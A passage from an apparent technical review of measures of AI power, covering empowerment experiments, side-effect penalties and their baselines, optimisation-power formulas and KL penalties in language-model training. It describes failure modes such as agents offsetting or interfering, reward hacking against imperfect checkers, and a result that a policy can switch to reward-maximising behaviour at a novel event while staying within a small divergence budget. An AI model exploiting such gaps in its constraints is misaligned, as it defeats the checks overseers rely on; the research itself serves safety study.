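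The method trains two policies together. The first learns a range of skills, which are ways of behaving that respond to events as they happen, and a classifier predicts from the results which skill the agent used. A starting state's estimated empowerment is higher when the classifier can distinguish more of the skills used from that state. The second policy learns to reach states where the estimate is high. In each game, the second policy acts for 100 steps, then a randomly chosen skill acts for 900. Ji and colleagues describe this as accruing power and then spending it, which corresponds closely to the distinction between potential and exercised power.

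After a billion steps of training, the agent regularly completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no task reward. It collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table, used it to make tools, and killed or dodged zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. An agent rewarded only for survival learned to survive but not to craft anything complex, so in a world this rich, maximising empowerment no longer leads to the same behaviour as trying to stay alive.

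Some of these results are better supported than others. The achievement count covers the whole game, including the 900 steps in which the agent was using a skill rather than seeking empowerment. In one game that the paper breaks down, the agent gathered wood and made a table and a sword in the first phase, but made the pickaxe and the furnace later, while using individual skills. The illustrations of house-building come from single training runs. Ji and colleagues measured outcomes by the contents of the agent's inventory, so the agent would be expected to collect things. The older block world gives better evidence that agents gather material, because the agent did so there even though outcomes were measured only by its position.

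### Affecting other agents' options

Each agent in the block world shaped its surroundings to suit its own body. At every turn, Salge and colleagues calculated how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have had in the same place. The climber's finished world gave the flyer and the non-climber less empowerment than it gave the climber, and the flyer's world suited the other two badly. Since the rule did not include other agents' options, any effects on them were accidental, and some were good. For about a hundred turns, the climber's half-built world happened to suit a flyer, and another climber could have used the staircases.

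Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, let agents maximise empowerment in each other's presence. They treat other agents' actions as noise that reduces an agent's control over its own future. Each agent's best way of probing the world depends on how the others probe it, so the method adjusts each agent's probing in turn until no agent can improve its own score by changing its probing alone.

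The first experiment had two motorised pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent's empowerment was its influence on its own angle over a 1.3-second horizon. When one motor was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were about equal, both agents could reach the top, but each generally had less empowerment than the stronger agent in an unequal pair. So they cooperated because they were similarly strong, not out of concern for each other.

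The stronger pendulum resembles a power-seeker more closely than any of the solitary agents, because it gains by leaving another agent worse off. Its objective doesn't reward dominance, but the tendon makes each agent's freedom limit the other's, and the stronger agent prevails. When Shah and colleagues instead had one agent maximise the other's empowerment, the helped agent got upright even with motors too weak to do so alone. Designers of AI assistants have tried the same approach, with the assistant maximising a human's empowerment.

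The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed, each with a built-in tendency to line up with its neighbours. Without further control, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment fell as individuals lost control of their headings. When each agent steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a variant with 100 agents, 99 worked to empower the remaining one, the leader. The leader moved against the flock, while the others lined up and gave up their freedom to choose a direction.

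Agents that share a world almost inevitably affect one another's options, but the form of the effect is much less robust. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with an earlier model in which agents maximised the number of different views they could have of their neighbours. Those agents gathered together and flew the same way. The models differ in other ways, but Shah and colleagues stress that the choice of sensor matters. Their method also assumes that each agent's control is weak enough for its effects to add up linearly, which may not hold for agents that can transform their environment.

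### High capacity without useful behaviour

The sensor also decides what a solitary agent does. Ji and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged "ant" and a robot gripper as well as in Crafter, and in each case chose which features of the world counted as outcomes:

| World | What counted as an outcome | Where the agent went |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in an arena with a ball | All 42 features, including joint angles | The centre of the arena |
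| Ant in an arena with a ball | The ball's position | The ball |
| Gripper with three blocks | The blocks' positions | Just behind the blocks |
| Crafter | The inventory | Towards materials and tools |

The ant had the same body and arena in the first two rows. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues deliberately left out health, hunger and thirst. Otherwise, the agent would have gained empowerment from precise control over its own health, including the ability to damage it.

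If the features are poorly chosen, an agent can score highly while doing nothing meaningful. In the version with all 42 features, one form of the method taught the ant skills that differed only in tiny movements, but the classifier could tell them apart, so the estimated information was high. Adding noise to the classifier's inputs is meant to prevent this, but it was not enough here. For risk assessment, this is the most serious of the reported failures, because the score rises without any gain in power.

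Idleness is less of a problem for the measure. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can settle beside one controllable object with many states, such as a toy, and never leave. Other agents may disturb it, or the group may divide the toys among themselves. Belikov proposes an experiment in which scarce resources would make staying beside a toy unsustainable. An agent that stays there is useless as an explorer, but its score may still accurately reflect what it could do.

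The non-climbing agent in the block world is a similar case. Its score included underground positions it could have reached by digging, although it never dug because it could not have climbed back. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only states from which the agent can return. That may make a better motive, but it would be worse for assessing danger, since some of the worst things a system could do are irreversible.

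Approximations change results too. The island, the cave and the dam differed only because of chance in which action sequences were sampled. Sampling also favours places that the agent can reach in many ways, because random plans are more likely to find them. Jung and colleagues traced one of their bicycle's falls to too few samples. In the four-room and cart experiments, by contrast, the agent's behaviour varied only because of errors in the estimate, so better estimates would have made it even more repetitive.

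Older estimation methods did badly in the larger worlds. Ji and colleagues found that the decoder method of Mohamed and Rezende left the ant almost motionless. Another method sometimes led the ant to kick the ball into a corner, where the ball has the fewest places to go. Neither method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues had to rebuild both, and the comparison depends partly on how well they did this.

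Adding empowerment to an ordinary reward also gives mixed results. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, added an empowerment-like bonus in small grid worlds where the agent earned a reward only on finishing. In a world of three rooms, the bonus cut the average time to success from 6.7 million steps to 670,000, but a bonus for novelty cut it to 330,000. In a corridor with a locked door, the empowerment-like bonus was the fastest of the three methods, and in a third world the methods did not differ significantly. The bonus tracks empowerment only under three assumptions about the networks that compute it, so these results are weak evidence about empowerment itself.

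The same doubt applies to the Crafter agent. A reward that estimates empowerment includes a correction term that discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues left the term out for the first 30 per cent of training and then phased it in. The agent learned far fewer achievements when they included the term from the start. It completed more than nine, the highest count in the study, when they left the term out throughout training, but its reward was then not an estimate of empowerment.

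## Divergence from a baseline world or policy

A divergence measure starts from an agent's actual behaviour, whereas an evaluator can calculate empowerment without knowing what the agent will do. To measure divergence, the evaluator must choose a baseline to compare the results of that behaviour with, and a distance that turns the difference into a number. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats these as separate design decisions and traces different failures to each.

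Most of these measures come from work on side effects. A robot carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because nothing in its reward depends on the vase. To discourage this, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the distance between them and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the robot walks round the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly. A robot that has to make an omelette still breaks eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

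On its own, the distance $d$ measures exercised power but not potential power. The two AI agents that don't change the payroll both score zero, although only one has the password.

### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Measuring divergence from it attributes every later change to the agent, including changes caused by other people or the weather. An agent penalized for this divergence can therefore gain by stopping other people from changing things, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In their Sushi world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and can do so in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Since eating the sushi is irreversible, an agent penalized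 for departures from the starting state has a reason to knock the dish away.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) compares the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Measured against this baseline, the AI's effects include everything people do because they know it is running. Armstrong and Levinstein want to exclude such effects, so they propose sealing the AI in a box where nobody can tell whether it is active. Someone measuring power might prefer to keep them, since people may defer to a system before it has done anything.

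Later work mostly uses an inaction baseline, in which the agent is present but does nothing at any step. This removes the incentive to interfere, because the person eats the sushi in the baseline too. But it creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting and demonstrate in their Vase world. A vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure, and the agent incurs a penalty at every later step. After collecting the reward, the agent does best to put the vase back on the belt and let it break.

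The stepwise inaction baseline, from Turner and colleagues, is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at its last step. With this baseline, the agent is penalized once for removing the vase, when it receives the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines other than "never switched on" with agents that learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and its rate of random exploration fell steadily to zero over the first 9,000. The researchers used a perfect model of the world to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. For each penalty, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour by their own standard, which the agents never saw. They scaled the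 scores so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference or offsetting, and averaged them over 20 runs. The table gives the results for one distance, discounted relative reachability, which measures how much harder other states have become to reach.

| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction throughout | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
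| Vase | 0.98 | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |

In both worlds, the wrong baseline made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. The zeros are stronger evidence than the high scores because the researchers chose each weight by checking for the behaviour they wanted. A zero therefore means that none of the eight weights worked, while a high score shows only that at least one works in a very small world.

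The distance also affects whether a bad incentive changes the agent's behavior. One penalty depended only on how hard it was to return to the baseline state. In the Sushi world, the agent could never return to the starting state, so this penalty stayed at its maximum whatever the agent did and caused no interference. In the Vase world, some penalties that applied only to irreversible changes did not lead to offsetting, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so was not penalized.

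### Problems with doing nothing

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline at that point already includes a vase about to break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts at each step, one starting after the agent's action and the other after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both. The vase breaks only in the first forecast, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

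Looking ahead also creates a problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates it with an agent that goes out shopping. If the agent leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it does not reduce the penalty, even though the owner wants this offsetting. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between undoing the goal of a task, such as rescuing a vase, and undoing something the agent did only as a means, such as opening a door. None of the baselines above makes this distinction. A causal model of the task could do so in principle, at least when the task has a definite goal state.

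Another limitation of the stepwise baseline for measuring power is that it captures an agent taking power but not holding it. Suppose an agent changes the locks of an office on Monday and does nothing for the rest of the week. By Tuesday the baseline includes the new locks, so the agent's divergence is zero, although the staff still cannot get in. The inaction baseline captures both taking and holding power, because it compares the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing from the start.

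Doing nothing can also be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. A crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. Starting the comparison earlier does not always help. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over from a human when the car is already moving, in which case even inaction from the start would cause a crash.

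The car also shows how much a measurement of power depends on its baseline. An AI driver that stays on the road has enormous power when compared with doing nothing, because it saves its passengers' lives every few seconds, but it changes almost nothing compared with a competent human driver. A baseline that follows the road would be better for most purposes, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. A trusted policy is therefore a fifth kind of baseline, which is useful only if a trustworthy policy is available.

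### Distances between outcomes

A distance between two worlds has to ignore most of their differences, because everything an agent does changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and so votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that the AI's impact should count as low despite the large consequence, because many trifles could have swung the election and nobody could have predicted that this one would. They therefore compare the probabilities of future worlds, as estimated in advance, instead of two particular histories. Lindner and colleagues recommend the same for chaotic environments, where two histories soon differ in countless details whatever the agent does. A penalty on those differences either stops the agent from acting at all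 or, with a lower weight, fails to distinguish a change in the weather from real damage.

One way to leave out unimportant differences is to describe the world by a long list of features. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest millions or billions of them, as varied as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. No single feature matters much. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing many of them. If $V$ is a complete set of values for the features and $X$ is the event that the AI comes on, one possible distance is

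$$R = \max_{V} \big| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \big|$$

With so many features, this maximum can be misleadingly small. Suppose the world is equally likely to have any of a million sets of feature values with the AI on, and any of a different million with the AI off. The two distributions don't overlap, so their total variation is 1, yet $R$ is only one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as an example and mention softer versions, which would need to add up small differences across many sets of values.

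KL divergence adds up differences, but it is infinite on a complete description of the world, because every state that is possible with the AI running has probability zero with it off, and vice versa. Coarse features solve this as long as they leave out the AI itself and its direct traces, such as its electricity consumption.

KL divergence can also be interpreted as the average evidence that the outcome provides about which case is real. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a similar test, in which an observer 50 years later receives a growing random sample of facts about the world and tries to work out whether the AI was ever switched on. The fewer facts the observer needs before the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one (3.3 bits), the greater the AI's impact.

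None of these distances depends on whether a change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, so it would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. A measure of danger has to distinguish good changes from bad ones, but a measure of power doesn't, because the concept of power doesn't either.

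### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a distance that takes account of direction. It represents how unlikely it is that events would have turned out at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, if nothing had been steering them:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

Suppose a robot has to put away eleven toys. By default, each toy is equally likely to end up in the box or on the floor, independently of the others, so the chance that all eleven are put away is 1 in 2048. A robot that puts them all away has exerted 11 bits of optimisation power. If it misses one toy, its score falls to 7.4 bits, because the default chance of doing at least as well is 12 in 2048: there are eleven ways to miss one toy and one way to miss none. If it misses two, its score falls to 4.9 bits.

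The KL divergence of a perfectly tidy room from the default is also 11 bits. The divergence is the same if the robot reliably leaves every toy on the floor, because that arrangement is just as unlikely by default. The robot's optimisation power when it leaves every toy on the floor is zero if it prefers tidy rooms, since every possible outcome is at least as good, and 11 bits if it prefers mess.

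An evaluator therefore has to know what the system prefers, which is often uncertain. Inferring the preference from the result alone is unreliable, because thirty coin tosses always produce some sequence, and anyone who assumes that a mind wanted exactly that sequence will credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky requires a theory about what a mind wants to save more bits in predicting later events than it takes to describe the theory.

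The score also depends on the default. If the children put everything away on half of all evenings, the robot's tidy room scores 1 bit instead of 11. Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 essay that restates Yudkowsky's proposal in terms of a default distribution, raised this problem. One argued that getting a taco should count as harder in a desert than in Berkeley, and that choosing the default that makes it so is "the entire problem". Another early objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay was that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, so the number does not isolate intelligence, though this is an advantage in a measure of power.

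### Six requirements that conflict

*Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) looks for a better formula by listing the requirements it should satisfy. It starts from the default probabilities of outcomes, the probabilities that result from an action, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical value. The table below lists its six formal requirements. The second and third are there because a utility function has no natural unit or zero point, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The last, linearity, means that the score of an uncertain result is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. The paper adds an informal seventh requirement, that the measure should be interesting and not just a restatement of expected utility.

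| Requirement | Yudkowsky | Altair | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes in the inputs change the score only slightly | No | Yes | Yes |
| The unit of utility makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The zero point of utility makes no difference | Yes | No | Yes |
| The score is zero if expected utility is unchanged | No | Yes | Yes |
| Higher expected utility always gives a higher score | No | Yes | Yes |
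| Linearity | Yes | Yes | No |

The first six requirements together rule out the seventh, or nearly do. Linearity means that the measure gives each outcome a number and averages these numbers. The averages rank actions exactly as expected utility does only if the numbers are the original utilities, possibly with a different unit and zero point. The measure must also be zero when nothing changes, which sets the zero point at the default. The measure is therefore the gain in expected utility over the default, in some chosen unit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel treat this as moderately strong evidence, but not proof, that no interesting measure satisfies all six, since a cleverly chosen unit might still make one interesting.

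Yudkowsky's measure fails the requirement about higher expected utility because it uses only the order of outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Guaranteeing the middle outcome gives an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while an even chance of the best and the worst gives an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. Alex Altair's measure, also in the table, divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility, so the result depends on where the utility scale's zero is set.

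Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up linearity. Garrabrant's proposal starts from disturbance, a measure of how much an action changes the world regardless of anyone's goals, and defines optimisation as the least disturbance that would achieve a result at least as good. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, $p$ as the default distribution and $p_a$ as the result of the action, the score for an improvement is

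$$\mathrm{OP}_{+} = \min_{p' \succeq p_a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$$

where $p' \succeq p_a$ means that $p'$ has at least as much expected utility as $p_a$. A second term, built in the same way, covers actions that make things worse. An agent that turns the house upside down to tidy one room gets no more credit than an agent that tidies the room quietly. The formula discards the excess as wasted motion, but someone assessing risk would want to keep it, since the difference between the total disturbance and the least disturbance needed is a measure of side effects.

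The order of the two distributions greatly affects the score. If only a perfectly tidy room has any value, a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time scores 6.6 bits. A robot that never fails scores infinity, because untidy rooms have some probability under the default and none under the result. Swapping the distributions changes these scores to 10.8 and 11 bits.

### Keeping a trained policy near a base policy

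The most widely used divergence measure in AI development compares policies, not worlds. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it by reinforcement learning. In the common method that uses human feedback, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, explains, the system earns a reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. With $\pi$ for the policy under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, training maximises

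$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the divergence uses natural logarithms, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ has a simple form. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, with rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that earns a reward of 1 becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to one that earns 0. Two responses that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this to training in which a program checks the answers. If an eighth of the reference model's accepted answers to a question are wrong, an eighth of the ideal policy's accepted answers will be wrong too.

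This divergence is a poor measure of power. A chatbot that learns to talk like a pirate moves far from its reference model without gaining control of anything, while a model that stays close to its reference could still shut down a power station with a single unusual action. The opening post of *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base*, a forum discussion of such penalties, notes that developers would really want to limit changes in outcomes, and a commenter doubts that the penalty does much to restrain a model's long-term plans.

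The penalty limits outcomes in one sense, because in the same environment the probabilities of outcomes cannot diverge by more than the probabilities of whole sequences of actions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a standard inequality to show that the probability of a bad response can change by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the divergence in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). At 0.02 nats, the change is at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the limit is at least 100 points, so it imposes no constraint. With 10 nats, an agent could always do something under its control that the reference policy would do once in 22,000 attempts.

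### Why a small divergence may not be safe

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, accept that limiting KL divergence from a trusted policy offers real protection. If trusted people would never take some action, any policy that might take it has infinite divergence from theirs. But developers have only a model that predicts what such people would do, and because that model has not seen everything, it must give some probability to actions those people would never take.

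Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, and a model that imitates them assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A system that takes the action with that same probability has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people. This can happen even when the model imitates the people well, because good imitation ensures only that the people's divergence from the model is small. In this example it is about 0.001 bits.

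Their main theorem shows that an agent can exploit this gap. It concerns an idealised predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives a program of $L$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-L}$. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then acts to maximise reward. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the second program starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. No record of human behaviour from before the event can separate the two, so when the event happens, the predictor still gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of about $2^{-\Delta}$. Switching to that behaviour therefore adds about $\Delta$ bits of divergence in total, however long the agent continues it.

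The divergence required is small when the event and the goal are simple to describe, and the goal "collect as much reward as possible" is very simple. More training data helps only because the simplest events gradually stop being new, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extraordinarily slowly. The danger also depends on their assumption that near-maximal reward is harmful, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward and stop people from interfering.

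Their experiment used Mixtral, an openly available language model, to play both the teacher and the student in a conversation. The researchers trained only the teacher with reinforcement learning, and its reward was a second model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They set a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the original model per episode, instead of penalizing divergence. Each episode was 256 tokens (word fragments) long, so the smaller budget averages about 0.04 nats per token.

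When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no divergence. When allowed 10 nats, the teacher used most of them to switch to silence and succeeded less often. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations of this kind would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so they infer that the agent diverged more from people than from the model that imitated them. A language model that compared transcripts preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat version 85 per cent of the time, and the 10-nat version to the 20-nat version 82 per cent of the time.

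The evidence comes from six trained agents on one narrow task, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. It supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple behaviour with little divergence from the baseline. It does not show that the behaviour with the highest reward is generally simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The case for applying a safety limit to the total divergence is more secure, because behaviour can change completely even when the divergence per token is tiny.

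Replacing KL divergence with another distance does not necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. They propose changing the baseline to a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the trusted people and assigns each action its lowest probability under any of them. When the models differ, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remaining probability goes to asking for help. With high probability, a system that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people themselves. No one knew how to build a practical version, so they could not test one.

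### Replies and later evidence

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another argued that rewards can specify more than examples of behaviour can, since a person can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to imagine each step towards it. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this, and expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level at best. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same trade-off for ordinary penalties, where a strong penalty holds the system to the level of a mediocre reference policy and a weak one lets it exploit mistakes in the reward.

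*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more constructive response by changing both what the penalty compares and how it measures the difference. In a simulated pandemic, penalising divergence in the states the agent visited gave a best score of −10.2, against −12.2 for penalising divergence in its actions (higher is better). The paper also replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a rare event becomes common. If the reference policy does something once in 22,000 attempts, a policy that always does it has a KL divergence of 10 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000. Using chi-squared divergence allows a guarantee about the true reward, provided that the training reward correlates with it under the reference policy. The drawback is that the system cannot go far beyond what the reference policy already does.

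Moya and colleagues point out that a divergence penalty restricts how far a policy moves but not in which direction, whichever distance is used. If a checker accepts both correct answers and cheats, the training record doesn't distinguish them, so no method that relies on that record alone can guarantee fewer cheats without also risking fewer correct answers. Someone has to inspect some of the accepted answers, and Moya and colleagues show how to use these audits to correct the training.

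Training may also produce a policy that differs from the ideal one the penalty defines. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 64 multiplication problems without a KL penalty, using a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each problem as well as the right one. At the start, 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for every problem, training cut that share to 2.5 per cent, because having an answer rejected on one problem made the model less likely to give it on others. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share ended at 16 per cent, a change within the margin of error. With a larger learning rate, it rose by an average of 60 percentage points.

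Penalising divergence from a baseline is no longer universal practice. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published method for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty on the grounds that such models have to move far from where they started. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), however, reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a weight of just 0.0001 prevented this. A weight that small still allows far too much divergence to rule out any particular behaviour.

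## How capacity and divergence are related

Empowerment seems to need no baseline, because an evaluator can calculate it without asking what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But mutual information already compares each action with a reference, which is the agent's own average outcome. For an agent in a given state, let $P_a$ be the probabilities of the outcomes that follow action $a$, and let $p(a)$ be the probability that the agent chooses $a$. The average outcome is the mixture $\bar P = \sum_a p(a) P_a$. Someone who knows how often the agent takes each action, but not which one it has just taken, should expect this mixture. Then

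$$I(A;S') = \sum_a p(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_a \,\|\, \bar P)$$

The formula follows from $I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$. $H(S')$ is the average surprise of an observer who expects $\bar P$, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the average surprise of an observer who knows the action. For each action, the first observer's average extra surprise is the KL divergence of $P_a$ from $\bar P$. Karl and colleagues define empowerment directly as the maximum of this divergence averaged over actions.

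*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an agent that can press a button to cut the power to a million houses, or leave it alone. Suppose that pressing the button always causes a blackout and that there is never one otherwise. If the agent decides by tossing a fair coin, its average outcome is a 50% chance of a blackout. The outcome of each action diverges from that average by 1 bit, so the mutual information between action and outcome is 1 bit, which is also the channel capacity. If the agent presses nine times in ten, the average outcome is a 90% chance of a blackout and the mutual information falls to 0.47 bits. If it always presses, the mutual information is zero, because the average outcome is then the same as the outcome of pressing.

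### What the built-in baseline means

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) gives this reference a physical interpretation. It is what we would get by cutting the wire that carries the agent's action to the world and feeding the loose end random actions in the same proportions, so that each action the world receives is independent of what the agent chose. If nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, the KL divergence between the real system and the rewired one equals the mutual information. In the paper's medical example, cutting the wire means giving the same number of vaccinations to people at random instead of to those who decided to have one.

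Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as factual influence and capacity as potential influence. They prefer mutual information for statistical work because capacity also depends on the effects of actions that rarely or never occur, which are hard to estimate from sparse data. Evaluators of AI systems have a reason to prefer capacity, because a system may be able to take a dangerous action that it has never taken.

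Mutual information can also miss influence that an agent exercises all the time. Suppose demand for electricity is high or low at random, an agent always sets supply to match, and any mismatch causes a blackout. Blackouts never happen, so the mutual information between the agent's actions and the outcome is zero, even conditional on demand. If supply instead varied at random, independently of demand, half of all periods would bring a blackout. Janzing and colleagues therefore measure influence by the divergence of the actual system from this randomised one, which is 1 bit here. They criticise directed information for a similar failure, because it can be zero for two processes that perfectly copy each other. Capacity avoids the problem in this example, because the agent could cause or prevent a blackout at either level of demand.

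The built-in baseline is convenient when no natural one exists. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to detect when a robot arm could affect an object. They considered comparing events with what would normally have happened, but that is hard to compute, and some agents have no action that leaves the world undisturbed, so they used the average outcome of uniformly random actions instead. In a simulated pick-and-place task, their measure identified the moments of possible influence with an average precision of 0.96 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.77 for a rule based on physical contact. The comparison is approximate because the correct answers came from a rough rule about how far the arm could move in one step.

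Seitzer and colleagues fix the action probabilities instead of maximising over them, so their measure is a lower bound on one-step empowerment. The measure applies to situations, not individual actions. An arm that moves away from an object within reach still counts as having influence, because another movement would have shifted the object.

### Average divergence from any baseline

The average outcome is only one possible reference. For any other baseline $Q$, such as the world without the agent, a simple identity connects divergence to mutual information:

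$$\sum_a p(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_a \,\|\, Q) = I(A;S') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P \,\|\, Q)$$

It follows from writing the ratio $P_a/Q$ as $(P_a/\bar P) \times (\bar P/Q)$, taking logarithms and averaging over actions and outcomes. The first term on the right measures how much the outcome depends on which action the agent takes. The second measures how far the agent's usual mix of actions has moved the world from the baseline.

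Suppose that without the agent there is a 1 in 1024 chance of a blackout. Pressing the button then diverges from the baseline by $\log_2 1024$, or 10 bits. Not pressing diverges by $\log_2(1024/1023)$, or about 0.0014 bits, because it removes a small risk. The table shows how the average divergence splits for agents with different habits.

| How often the agent presses | Average divergence from the baseline | Mutual information | Divergence of the average outcome |
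|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0014 bits | 0 | 0.0014 bits |
| Once in 1024 times | 0.0112 bits | 0.0112 bits | 0 |
| Half the time | 5.0007 bits | 1 bit | 4.0007 bits |
| Always | 10 bits | 0 | 10 bits |

All four agents have the same capacity, 1 bit, because they have the same button. The agent that always presses it changes the world greatly, but none of its 10 bits of divergence is mutual information. The agent that presses it once in 1024 times produces blackouts exactly as often as they occur in the baseline, so all of its small divergence is mutual information.

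KL divergence is never negative, so the average divergence from any baseline is at least the mutual information. The average divergence is smallest when the baseline is the agent's own average outcome. Two evaluators who disagree about the baseline will therefore still agree on the mutual information, and their average divergences will differ only because of the last term of the identity.

### The smallest worst-case divergence

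The average can hide an extreme action that the agent rarely takes. For the worst case, the redundancy–capacity theorem gives an exact answer:

$$\max_{p} I(A;S') = \min_Q \max_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_a \,\|\, Q)$$

The left-hand side is the capacity. The right-hand side is the largest divergence of any action from the baseline, with the baseline chosen to make that divergence as small as possible. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses the theorem to study agents that learn skills without a reward, and traces the theorem to work by Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko.

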